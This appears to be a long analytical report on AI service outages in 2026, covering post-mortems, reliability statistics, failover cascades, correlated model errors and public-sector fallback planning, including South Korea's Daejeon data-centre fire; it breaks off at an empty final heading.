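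A data centre with enough backup can keep running when a power line is cut. 杨 reports that SpaceX's first two sites opened with a fraction of the backup equipment that large cloud companies install, so one broken device could stop a whole cluster of chips. Early power failures had already forced the company's researchers to pause projects for hours and lose some training progress. SpaceX's new data-centre managers are adding backup power and cooling and want fuller testing before a site opens, even though this will probably slow expansion.

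Damage to a power line is not enough to identify which building failed. According to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by Measured AI, only one of the three sites draws firm power from the public grid, and the other two run on SpaceX's own gas plant in Mississippi. Damage to a public line would most likely stop the grid-connected site, but the gas plant also delivers its power through lines that builders can damage.

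Anthropic's recovery is consistent with losing some of its computing capacity. Its services were back 51 minutes before Grok, as one would expect if Anthropic moved work to other clouds while SpaceX was still restoring Memphis. Its models also recovered at different times. According to IsDown's summary, users saw "Overloaded" errors, which would suggest a shortage of chips, but a program wrote that summary and the word does not appear in Anthropic's updates. A fault in Anthropic's own software could also have disabled some models and not others.

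Claude's API failed along with the subscriber products. That could have happened even if Memphis handled only subscribers' requests, because those requests, once displaced, would have competed for the API's chips.

Google was also renting computing capacity from SpaceX, but CircleID found no Gemini incident for that day in Google's cloud status history. Some users reported trouble with Gemini, and Google did not confirm a wider outage. Google owns far more computing capacity than it rents, so it could perhaps absorb the loss of one supplier more easily than Anthropic.

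#### A rush of users to ChatGPT

ITPro reported a theory from X users that people who could not use Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. If so, this was an overload cascade between rival companies, as in the two-provider calculation earlier in this report. The timing is consistent with the theory, since ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude.

Most of the other evidence suggests that a rush of users from Grok and Claude did not cause OpenAI's outage. OpenAI blamed a routing error, meaning that its systems sent requests to the wrong place. Users saw "404" errors and failed logins, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). A 404 means that a server cannot find the page requested, which is a typical result of misdirected traffic. Overloaded servers more often respond slowly, time out or turn requests away. OpenAI also fixed the routing error at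 15:17, when Grok was still down and some Claude models were still failing. An overload caused by a rush should have lasted until those services came back, unless OpenAI found more capacity.

A weaker form of the theory could still be true, because extra traffic can expose a routing fault that would do no harm on a quiet day, or lead engineers to make a hurried change. The rush could also have contributed to the later errors, which Xinhua's account does not explain.

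#### A shared cloud or network

OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a failure at any of the three could have affected both companies. None of the three reported downtime on 3 September, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally.

The shared-cloud explanation is the weakest of the four. Public status pages can miss faults at smaller suppliers or faults that affect only a few customers, but a cloud or network failure large enough to stop two AI companies would normally disrupt many other businesses, which would have complained. According to Keenable, two other AI services, Perplexity and DeepSeek, had no reported problems.

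#### Coincidence

It would not be surprising for unrelated outages of ChatGPT and Claude to overlap. OpenAI published write-ups of four failures between 14 and 25 July 2026. If, for illustration, such failures began at random times, four times a month, the chance that one would start during the 3 hours 44 minutes from Claude's first errors to Grok's recovery would be about 2%. Claude had other outages of two to three hours on 24 August and on 29 July, the latter recorded in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6018* (2026). At two such outages a month, the chance that ChatGPT would fail during at least one of them in a year is about 40%.

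Under the same assumptions, the chance that Grok would fail within seven minutes of Claude, before or after, is only about one in 800 for any single outage and about 3% over a year. All these figures are probably too low, because failures are not random. Engineers make more changes during working hours, when demand also peaks. Even so, coincidence can easily explain why ChatGPT failed the same morning but is a poor explanation for Claude and Grok failing together.

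Most likely, the Memphis outage stopped Grok and contributed to Claude's trouble, while ChatGPT failed for a separate reason. OpenAI is not known to rent from SpaceX, which also counts against a single cause for all three. The companies involved have directly confirmed only the Memphis outage, the harm to unnamed partners and OpenAI's routing error. OpenAI has since published a write-up of its incident, but it can't show why Grok or Claude failed.

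### Earlier failures and their causes

Other outages at OpenAI and Anthropic have better explanations, and they show how many routes there are to the same error message.

| Date | Service | Cause | Duration | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI | New monitoring software overwhelmed the control plane | About 4 hours | Engineers cut the load on the control plane and removed the software |
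| June 2025 | OpenAI | An operating-system update disconnected many chip servers | More than 10 hours | Engineers reconnected the servers |
| August–September 2025 | Claude | Misrouted requests and two other bugs lowered answer quality | About 6 weeks | Anthropic corrected the routing and undid faulty changes |
| 3 March 2026 | Claude | Not published | 7.5 hours, on and off | Several attempted fixes |
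| 14 July 2026 | ChatGPT | A routing change sent users to too few machines | 40 minutes | OpenAI reversed the change |
| 19 July 2026 | ChatGPT, Codex | Loss of a database copy overloaded the rest | 57 minutes | Engineers moved traffic to other regions by hand |
| 23 July 2026 | ChatGPT, API, Codex | A supplier's network maintenance went wrong | 6 hours 42 minutes | The supplier reversed the change and lifted its traffic blocks |

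#### Software that overwhelmed its own control plane

In December 2024 OpenAI installed monitoring software meant to make its systems more reliable. An outage began four minutes later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*. OpenAI's machines are grouped into clusters managed by Kubernetes, a widely used program that assigns work to machines. The new software made every machine in a cluster send demanding requests to the cluster's control plane, and each request took more work to process in larger clusters, according to the post-mortem quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*.

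The total load therefore grew with the square of the number of machines. A cluster of 2,000 machines would put 400 times as much load on its control plane as a cluster of 100, so a test on a small cluster could easily miss the problem.

The machines that answered users' requests had not broken, but they used the control plane to find one another. Engineers also needed it to remove the software that was overwhelming it. They regained access by shrinking the clusters, blocking some of the traffic to the control plane and giving it more capacity. Amazon's Virginia outage ten months later was similar in that machines still worked but nobody could direct them.

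In June 2025, a routine operating system update cut many of OpenAI's GPU servers off from the network, and the servers still connected could not handle all the requests. ChatGPT and the API had problems for more than ten hours because OpenAI could not quickly replace the lost capacity.

#### Overload inside one company

The failure of 19 July 2026 is a well-documented overload cascade. During cloud maintenance, OpenAI lost one regional copy of a database that its identity service used to recognise users. The remaining copies in the region could not handle the full load, so requests to them slowed or failed. Caches, which store recent answers to reduce load on the database, then became less effective, which increased the load further. Automatic failover moved too little traffic out of the region, so protective software began rejecting requests, according to OpenAI (2026).

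Rejecting requests limited the damage. OpenAI had spare capacity in other regions but no reliable automatic way to reach it. The service began to recover once engineers started moving traffic there by hand, 38 minutes after the trouble began. OpenAI now plans to check explicitly that its services can survive the loss of a database copy.

OpenAI (2026) explains that on 14 July a configuration change concentrated ChatGPT's web traffic on a small part of the available capacity. The machines there became overloaded while others had room, so a lack of chips was not the problem that day either. On 25 July, according to OpenAI, another configuration update broke logins by introducing routing changes that an internal service could not handle. These two failures make the company's explanation for 3 September more credible, because they show that its routing could fail without a rush of users from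 rival services.

#### A supplier's mistake

The clearest cascade from a supplier to a model provider began on 23 July 2026. One of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers was doing routine network maintenance when its maintenance system extended the work to more devices, including some that carried traffic into and out of a region. The work removed network routes, so OpenAI's services could not reach other systems they needed. OpenAI did not name the supplier in its account (OpenAI, 2026).

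OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic away from the region after about an hour. The supplier had restored its regional network by about 11:26 a.m. Pacific time, but a second wave of errors followed. The supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with junk traffic, switched on in additional regions and dropped traffic that OpenAI needed. The errors ended three hours after the network repair, only after the two companies had lifted those blocks and raised some network limits.

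The write-up does not explain what set off the protection. Traffic that moves suddenly between regions can resemble an attack, so the failover or the recovery may have triggered it. The second wave reached beyond the original region. An office that depended on OpenAI had no contract with the network supplier and could not have influenced the supplier's settings.

#### A surge in demand

Claude Opus 4.6 had intermittent errors for about 7.5 hours on 3 March 2026. The errors kept returning after attempted repairs, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), and the incident record gives no cause. Reports of a surge in demand are plausible, because Anthropic was then growing far faster than it had planned and was short of chips. A service with too few chips would also tend to fail again after each fix, as users returned and retried. But a misdiagnosed software fault would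 produce the same pattern.

The cause of the errors matters to a customer choosing a backup. If a surge of new users caused them, rival services might have been busy too, and so poor backups. If a software fault caused them, switching to a rival would probably have worked.

#### Six weeks of worse answers

Three bugs silently degraded Claude's answers in the longest incident in the table, which never appeared as an outage. Anthropic corrected the routing rules, finishing on its own platforms in mid-September, and undid the other faulty changes.

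Failover would not have helped an office during those weeks, because failover software normally reacts to errors and delays, and there were few of either. Staff would have had to notice that the summaries were worse, and they would have struggled to prove it, because the bugs affected only some requests and a second attempt could produce a good answer.

### Can one provider's failure bring down a rival?

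These incidents confirm that problems can spread from a supplier to a model provider (OpenAI in July 2026), from a provider to a reseller (Cursor in September), and from one overloaded part of a provider to the next. None of them confirms that a problem has spread from one model provider to a competitor.

On 3 September, ChatGPT ran for 80 minutes without a reported fault while Claude and Grok were failing. This suggests either that it had enough spare capacity for the people who switched or that few people did. It was a mild test, because many Claude models worked for at least part of the morning and ChatGPT is a much larger service than Grok. A long ChatGPT failure that sent its users to Claude or Grok would be far more dangerous, because the added load would be greater relative to the size of those services. OpenAI's outages of December 2024 and June 2025 were long enough to cause such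 a shift, but OpenAI's accounts of them cover its own systems and not its competitors' traffic.

If displaced users did overload a competitor, its records would show requests rising within minutes of the other company's failure, then slower answers and rejected requests if it ran out of capacity, and then a drop in load when the other service recovered. A user who sees an error message cannot tell overload from a bug.

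As CircleID observes, separate failures that overlap can cause much the same problem as a shared outage for an organisation whose only backup is another AI provider. During OpenAI's 34-minute routing error, caseworkers who normally used Claude Opus and opened ChatGPT as a backup could have found both unavailable. Software that switched automatically from Claude's API to OpenAI's might have kept working, because OpenAI's statement about the routing error mentioned only ChatGPT and Codex. However, IsDown's automatically written summary lists OpenAI's APIs among the affected services, so this is uncertain.

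The cause matters more when the office decides what to buy next. If a shared site caused the overlap, the office would need a backup that runs elsewhere. If a rush of users caused it, the office would need capacity reserved in advance. If the overlap was chance, a third provider or staff who can read the files themselves would be enough. A minute-by-minute record of ChatGPT's traffic between 13:00 and 15:00 UTC that day would show whether a rush took place.

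## Measurements of AI reliability and tests of switching providers

Individual outages show how AI services fail. An office deciding whether to pay for a backup also needs to know how often its main service fails, whether the backup would be running when it does, and how well the backup would do the work. Public figures on how often services fail come from users' complaints and providers' own logs, and both can mislead.

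### What users report

Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. Ookla analysed 3.72 million American reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). It counted the days when a service drew more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

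These numbers don't show that Claude was twenty times less reliable than ChatGPT. Claude drew almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 40% of the way through the study, so its median for the whole period comes from one of the quieter days after that, when far fewer people used it than in 2026. As its use grew, daily reports could easily reach ten times that low figure. ChatGPT already had a huge audience, so only a very large outage could multiply its reports by ten. It still had four of the five days with the most reports, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025.

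Reports about Claude nearly tripled between February and March 2026. Amodei gave a growth rate of 80 times a year for that quarter, or about 44% a month, so new users would account for only a small part of the rise. Claude probably became less reliable that month.

Report counts also depend on how many people use a service and whether they know what has failed. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT drew more than 35,000 reports in the United States at its peak and Claude about 1,400, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, although Claude's errors lasted longer. Gemini drew about 500 although it had no official outage. A caseworker whose summary button stops working would probably not appear in these numbers, because she may not know which company's model the button uses.

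### What providers log

Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected the outage and incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI posted on their status pages through August 2024.

| Service | Median time between incidents | Median time to resolve | Average availability |
|---|---|---|---|
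| OpenAI API | 2.0 days | 1.2 hours | 99.82% |
| ChatGPT | 2.0 days | 1.3 hours | 99.66% |
| Anthropic API | 2.1 days | 0.8 hours | 99.92% |
| Claude app | 1.7 days | 0.9 hours | 99.84% |

A service can have an incident every two days and still be available more than 99% of the time because most incidents are short or affect few users. At all three companies, more than 90% of incidents ended within ten hours, but 6% to 8% lasted more than a day. Incidents at all eight services peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time, and those at OpenAI and Anthropic were more common on weekdays. An American office that works those hours would therefore experience a disproportionate share of the downtime.

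The availability figures also give partial outages less weight. OpenAI counts each minute of a partial outage, which affects a relatively small share of users, as 0.3 of a minute, and Chu and colleagues applied the same rule to every service. All 25 outages of Anthropic's API in their data were partial, so their 1,675 minutes counted as 502. If every minute had counted in full, the API's availability would have been about 99.72% instead of 99.92%. A customer affected by all 25 outages would have lost service for the full 1,675 minutes.

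More recent figures for Anthropic are lower but were improving in mid-2026. Uptime Institute (2026) reports that the Claude API was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April, a level it calls substandard for business services. Anthropic's status page showed 99.17% on 10 June, and the company reported 99.46% on 26 August. Downtime thus fell from about 20 hours a quarter to about 12. In early September, Notebookcheck found 99.5% for Anthropic's API and 99.94% for OpenAI's, or about 11 hours of downtime a quarter compared with 80 minutes.

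Both companies average these figures over many models and types of customer. OpenAI warns that availability may vary with a customer's subscription and the model it uses. Anthropic lists its government product separately. That product had no recorded downtime in the 90 days to 26 August, while the claude.ai app was available 99.36% of the time. A public body that uses the ordinary API can't assume it would be as reliable as the government product.

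Independent trackers add their own counting rules. APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude down?* listed Claude's uptime as 85.33% for the 90 days to 23 October 2026, which would mean about 13 days of downtime. It also listed 51 incidents with a typical length of 71 minutes, which would total only about two and a half days. Much of the gap probably comes from the tracker's use of daily summaries and from one fault on Anthropic's developer console that stayed open for more than six days. Few customers would have experienced close to 13 days without Claude.

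Incident counts also depend on what providers choose to declare. APIStatus.watch's *API Reliability Report* (2026) counted 199 major or critical incidents in October 2026 across 84 services for software developers. Seven AI services accounted for 38 of them, more than any other category. That supports the impression that AI services fail more than most, but a company that is candid about how serious its faults are will look worse than one that isn't.

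Providers can post a fault in their logs only after they notice it. Of the 156 serious incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied at Microsoft, automatic alerts caught 115 before customers complained and missed the other 41. Logs are also weak evidence about causes. Only about 6% of the incident reports that Chu and colleagues collected included a post-mortem. Even within Microsoft, Ranganathan and colleagues blamed the inference engine for most incidents, whereas *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) names infrastructure as the main cause. The two studies may classify similar faults differently, since a machine that runs out of memory could count as an engine fault or an infrastructure fault.

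*FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) automated the collection of incident reports, which should make it easier to update such statistics. The project shares two researchers with the Chu study.

### Do rivals fail on the same days?

A backup service from the same company offers little protection. In Chu and colleagues' data, Anthropic's API had an outage on 83% of the days when the Claude app had one. OpenAI separated its services better, and its API had an outage on 49% of the days when ChatGPT did.

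The study found no correlation between different companies' outages and concluded that customers could use one company as a backup for another. Its counts support this for the APIs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs had outages on the same day only once, and about two such days would be expected by chance. The evidence is less clear for the chatbots, because ChatGPT and Claude had outages on the same day seven times, compared with the three or four expected by chance. Both chatbots fail mostly on weekdays, which explains part of the difference, but the numbers are too small to determine what explains the rest.

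The larger problem is the age of the data. In August 2024 OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic on Google's. Both now rent from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so an office should not assume their failures are still as independent as they were in 2024 until someone repeats the analysis with newer logs.

### How failover makes an outage worse

An office with two providers might tell its gateway to send requests to the second whenever the first returns an error. Pandey and Singh tried automatic failover with hundreds of simulated agents and a mock provider that imitated delays, usage limits and brief errors. Their gateway's connections failed in waves and the system locked up. A simple rule can turn a fault of a few seconds into a long outage as follows:

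1. The main provider returns errors for a few seconds, and every program waiting for an answer gets one at about the same moment.
2. The programs all retry together, so the provider rejects most of their requests and struggles to recover.
3. Retries multiply between layers. If the office's software tries three times, and for each attempt the gateway tries two providers three times each, one click can produce 18 requests.
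4. The gateway decides that the main provider is down and moves all its traffic to the backup at once. The backup has headroom for only part of it, so it slows down and starts rejecting requests too.
5. The office's software gives up on slow answers and asks again, while the backup's chips go on producing answers that nobody will read. Microsoft's engineers saw requests time out at the front of their system even though the machines behind it later finished the work.
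6. The main provider recovers and passes a test, and the gateway sends all the traffic back in one step, which can overload it again.

Pandey and Singh note that providers charge for the part of an answer they produced before a failure, so the office may also pay for each failed attempt, including retries.

The standard fix for synchronized retries, longer and random delays, worked when Pandey and Singh tried it on their 100 agents. Only one layer should retry, and its retries should be capped. A cap of 10% of normal traffic, for example, limits the extra load to 10%.

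A circuit breaker is software that stops sending requests to a provider after a set number of failures. It returns an error immediately instead of letting requests queue, then waits before letting a few test requests through. Pandey and Singh recommend putting one in the gateway, where it can act for every program at once. A circuit breaker protects the failing provider but can overload the backup if it diverts all traffic there, so the office should also limit how much traffic moves and increase it in stages.

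Load shedding means refusing some requests early so that the rest succeed. When bursts of traffic overwhelmed some of Microsoft's models, its engineers limited how many requests could wait in line and how much each customer could send. Service stabilized, and fewer requests timed out. An office can do the same by holding back routine summaries and sending only the files of claimants due a payment that week.

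Timeouts are simpler to reduce. Microsoft began sending long answers piece by piece, which keeps the connection active, and made other changes. For one customer, the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% to 0.47% between February and March 2025. Fewer timeouts also mean fewer retries, so the change helps before an outage starts.

### Responses marked successful that are wrong

Pandey and Singh classify failures by the layer where they begin and by whether ordinary monitoring would detect them. They call a failure loud if it produces an error, a crash or a rejected request, and silent if the system reports success.

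| Failure | Layer | Loud or silent |
|---|---|---|
| A health check freezes the gateway while other requests wait | Network | Loud |
| Two instructions to software tools merge into one | Streaming of answers | Silent |
| Simultaneous conversations overwrite one another | Conversation state | Silent |
| A count of open requests never falls, so the gateway locks the customer out | Limits and cost | Loud |
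| Programs retry at the same moment | Limits and cost | Loud |

The taxonomy's fifth layer, the model's own behaviour, is empty. Many people complain that a model has become worse, but Pandey and Singh found no such report with a cause they could trace and verify. Statistics would also undercount silent failures, because people don't report faults they haven't noticed.

When a provider fails in the middle of a conversation, the gateway has to send the backup everything said so far. In a test of this failover, the backup nearly always received the right history when five conversations ran at once. With 100, about 28% of conversations survived the switch intact, because the software kept all the histories in one shared store, where simultaneous conversations overwrote each other. Some requests reached the backup with fragments of other people's conversations. If this happened at a benefits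 office, one claimant's income could end up in another's summary.

Pandey and Singh's test shows that a failover drill with five users can miss a fault that appears with 100. The bug was in their own test software, so the test doesn't show how often commercial gateways have the same fault. An office should test with as many users as it has on a busy morning and read some of the answers.

The merged instructions came from a real gateway. A model that uses tools may issue two instructions in one turn, such as opening two different files, and it sends them in numbered fragments. The gateway gave every fragment the same number, so the customer's program joined the two instructions into one that made no sense. The error appeared only on the next turn and looked like a network fault. The gateway's developers have since fixed it.

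### What a substitute costs in quality

An office that switches models needs a replacement that is good at the same work. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) describes how a bank might draw up a shortlist. General leaderboards average many abilities, so a model that leads on exam questions may do badly at checking documents against rules. Hudson, who works at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, took published scores for 288 models on 452 benchmarks (standard tests), sorted the benchmarks into 41 work activities, such as processing information, and then sorted those activities into 38 areas of banking.

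Each benchmark's weight is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how far apart the best models score, the second how many recent models have a score, and the third how new the scored models are. A benchmark that separates the best models well (0.9) but has scores for few recent models (0.2) and mostly for older ones (0.3) gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.054, so it has little influence. An old test on which every good model scores above 90% also gets a low weight. The method then compares models in pairs on each benchmark, as chess ratings do, and gives each model a rating for each activity.

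This is a sensible way to narrow 288 models down to a few, but it has limits for choosing a backup. Ratings only compare models with each other, so the better of two models may still not be good enough to summarize a case file. A specialised test of compliance work gets a low weight if few models have scores on it, even if it is the most relevant test. The scores also come from published tests rather than the office's own prompts.

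The office therefore still has to test the backup on its own work. Hudson explains that this is slow because, in a regulated institution, a model has to pass supplier checks and a security assessment and be covered by a data-handling agreement before anyone can try it on internal files. An office that begins looking for a substitute during an outage will probably not finish these steps before the outage ends.

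Prompts and tools need checking too. Even specialists get technical settings wrong. In the Microsoft study, about four fifths of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues traced to model configuration involved missing or incorrect headers, the technical details sent with a request. An office that moves its usual prompt to an unfamiliar model can also get these settings wrong, or set up the model's calls to the office's other software incorrectly.

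### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An office may also use a second model to check the first, which works only if the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if they guessed |
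|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared a design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

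Suppose the benefits office asks two models to sort each claim into one of four categories and sends any disagreement to a caseworker. If the models behave like the average pair on the HELM leaderboard, the check will miss 60% of the claims that both get wrong. The office would have to test the models on its own claims to learn how often both are wrong.

Part of the agreement between models comes from flawed tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. The paper attributes this near-unanimity to faults in the test. If an answer key is wrong, good models will choose the same correct answer and be marked wrong. This could also make accurate models look more alike than they are, because mismarked answers make up a larger share of their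 recorded errors.

However, Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors on a task with no answer key. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted jobs and compared the ratings with people's. The researchers also simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each of which chose a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job. But if models make similar errors, a claimant whose file one model misjudges could also be misjudged by a different model on appeal.

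Kim and colleagues cite a parallel study by Goel and others, which also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The 2026 simulation of a financial market found the same pattern across companies. The models in the 2025 study are now old, so its percentages may no longer hold. If the trend has continued, today's best models make the same mistakes more often than those models did.

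For failover, this similarity is partly an advantage, because the checks that staff already carry out suit a backup that makes the same mistakes as the main model. A backup with different weaknesses gives a better second opinion but is a less predictable replacement, so the best model for checking the main model's work may not be the best one for emergencies.

### Running a model on the office's own hardware

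The least disruptive switch is to reach the same model by a different route, because the office would barely need to change its prompts. Anthropic's models are available directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's status page listed the claude.ai app as degraded while the API and the cloud versions were working. A second route wouldn't help if the fault were in the model itself or in chips that both routes share.

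Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, so the office can run one itself. Its requests then don't depend on a provider, the cloud or an internet connection. Notebookcheck considers a local model more dependable than a second subscription, though it accepts that local models don't match the quality of large cloud models. It mentions Muse Glimmer, a free model from Meta that needs a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

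A backup's independence from the main provider can matter more than its own reliability. Suppose the main provider is available 99.5% of the time. If an equally reliable second provider shared a tenth of its downtime with the first, the office would be without either for about 4.6 hours a year. A local server available only 99% of the time, but whose outages had unrelated causes, would cut that to about 26 minutes.

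That calculation assumes that the local server can handle the load, which is often the weak point. If 400 files arrive each day and the server can summarize only 100, somebody has to choose which 100. The office also has to deal with faults that the provider's engineers used to handle, such as timeouts, crashes and exhausted memory. A quarter of Microsoft's serious incidents took more than 32 hours to mitigate in April 2025 and more than 49 hours in May, and an office with two technicians is unlikely to do better.

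A smaller local model will also make more mistakes, and perhaps unfamiliar ones, since Kim and colleagues found that less accurate models agree less with other models. Staff can get used to these mistakes if the office sends the local model a small share of its real work every day. At 5% of 400 daily files, caseworkers would see 20 of its summaries a day, enough to notice within a week or two if it keeps leaving out changes of income.

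## How far public services depend on AI and whether they could run without it

During an outage, an office could switch to a second AI provider, have staff do the work by hand, use simpler software for part of it, or wait. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) offers a test for deciding which of these is realistic. Shelby, of the University of Oxford, wrote the test for regulated financial firms, but it suits a hospital or a benefits office just as well.

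An AI system is substitutable if the organisation could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. It is degradable if the service it supports could continue in a reduced form or without AI, for example with staff or fixed rules. It is irreducible if the service stops without it.

What counts as acceptable depends on the service's impact tolerance, the most disruption its operator has decided in advance to tolerate. Suppose the benefits office can bear a two-day delay. If its security team has already approved a second provider, the summaries are substitutable. If approval would take six weeks, the second provider can't help in an outage, but it could help if the first provider announced that it was closing in a year. So the same system can be substitutable in a slow failure and irreducible in a sudden one. Shelby's scheme doesn't capture this because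 it gives each system only one classification.

Shelby then considers how critical the service is. A critical service with an irreducible AI system needs the most work, including an exit plan, the board's attention and engineering to make the system replaceable. A critical service with a fallback needs regular rehearsals. For an unimportant service, the main danger is that staff gradually come to rely on it for important work.

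### When a fallback exists only on paper

Organisations often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby does not count a fallback as a control if it is documented but not resourced, and accepts human oversight only if the people are still employed, still know how to do the work and practise it often enough.

In one of Shelby's invented examples, a bank uses an AI assistant to answer customers' first questions. The assistant is degradable as long as the bank keeps a call centre large enough to take over. If managers later cut the call centre, the assistant moves towards irreducible, even though the software hasn't changed. In another, a firm replaces the rules engine that monitors its payments with a machine-learning model and then switches the old engine off. The firm now has a dependence it can't escape during an outage, possibly without anybody having decided to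 accept it.

Staff cuts can quickly have this effect. Suppose the benefits office receives 400 files a day, and each caseworker works seven hours a day and needs 10 minutes for a file with an AI summary and 40 minutes without one. The table shows how one day without AI would affect the office.

| Caseworkers | Files handled that day | Files left over | Working days to clear them after AI returns |
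|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 210 | 190 | About half a day |
| 10 | 105 | 295 | About 15 |

Ten caseworkers can run the office on an ordinary day, and that is the cheapest arrangement. But they have almost no spare time, so they need three weeks to catch up after a one-day outage. The office with 20 caseworkers has also halved its staff, but the same outage barely affects it. These figures assume that caseworkers still read files as fast as they used to. If they were out of practice and needed an hour for each file, ten of them would finish only 70 a day.

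Staff also have to know when to take over. Shelby argues that an impact tolerance should cover wrong answers as well as missing ones, and that the operator should set in advance a threshold at which it treats a degrading model as failed. Caseworkers at the benefits office could mark every change of income in 50 old files, and the office could then send those same files to the model every morning. If the model normally misses a change in 2% of files, the office could treat four or more misses in one morning as a failure. That rule would give four or five false alarms a year. If the miss rate rose to 10%, the rule would have about a three in four chance of catching the problem on the first morning. Shelby warns that degradation is harder to monitor when an organisation reaches a model through another company's interface, but this check needs only the model's answers.

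### What governments count

Public bodies mostly count their uses of AI. In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that the uses listed in 11 federal agencies' AI inventories had nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI had grown from 32 to 282. In Britain, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes each. Both sets of figures are old, and the current totals are almost certainly much higher.

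A higher total would still be a poor measure of dependence, because a tool that tidies emails and a tool that screens benefit claims each count as one use. American agencies also flag "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that affects people's rights or safety. That flag is based on the harm a wrong answer can do, so it can miss uses that an agency depends on. A program that sorts incoming post might not qualify, but an agency that no longer employed anyone to sort post would stop working without it.

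To measure dependence, an auditor would have to ask who would do the work if the tool stopped, how much they could finish in a day, and when they last did it. The auditors' totals include none of this, so they can show that AI is spreading through central government but not how many functions belong in each of Shelby's classes.

### The Daejeon fire

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at the main data centre of South Korea's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs computers for much of the central government. The outage showed what the government could do without, though the systems it lost were mostly ordinary software, not AI.

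The fire began during work to move lithium backup batteries out of the computer rooms, which the service had decided to do as a precaution after a fire at another data centre in 2022. The contractors illegally passed the work down a chain of subcontractors to two companies that were not registered for electrical work. These companies dismantled the batteries without fully cutting the power, and the state's auditors presume that sparks between two racks started the fire, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). Five months before the fire, an official had turned down a fire inspection because the server rooms were a security zone, as The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports.

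The data centre fire in South Korea burned for almost 22 hours. The public lost access to Korea Post, the mobile identity app and Government24, the state's main website for services. Agencies could not verify identities or issue public records as usual, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze* (2025).

#### The missing backups

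Only 4.3% of the servers at Daejeon had disaster recovery that starts a standby server at once, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). Other systems had copies of their data but no machines ready to run them, and 352 systems had remote backup. A copy of the data prevents permanent loss, but engineers still have to find servers, install the software and reconnect everything.

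The government's private cloud needed protection for both its servers and the cloud software that ran on them. The Asia Business Daily's *Redundancy Not Implemented in Cloud Environment* explains that the service had built the protection for the servers but had not finished it for the software. A model provider would have the same weakness if it had spare chips but no working control plane to direct them.

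Officials had planned a backup centre in Gongju since 2008, but a lack of money and other problems had kept it closed (The Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints*), so it could not have served as a fallback.

#### The recovery

Three days after the fire, the South Korean government expected to need up to a month to recover the 96 systems that the fire had damaged directly (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). It first counted 647 halted systems and corrected the figure to 709 on 9 October, so officials had an incomplete list for almost two weeks. By then, 27.2% of the 709 were working again (The Asia Business Daily, *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*). The last systems returned on 30 December, after 95 days (The Asia Business Daily, *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days*).

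The auditors found that the service's emergency manual set no target times for restoring systems according to their importance, so engineers started with the most badly damaged rooms instead of the most important services. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and ten of those took more than four. Some government work data was permanently lost. The service had estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won ($44.4 million), but the auditors' estimate, which includes social costs, was 351.1 billion won.

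An AI outage alone should do less harm, because the agency would still have its records and its other software. The lessons about planning still apply. A benefits office that uses one model for urgent payments, routine letters and internal notes should decide before an outage which of these tasks gets the backup's limited capacity. It also needs a complete list of the places where it uses a model, including those inside software it bought for another purpose.

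### Health and emergency calls

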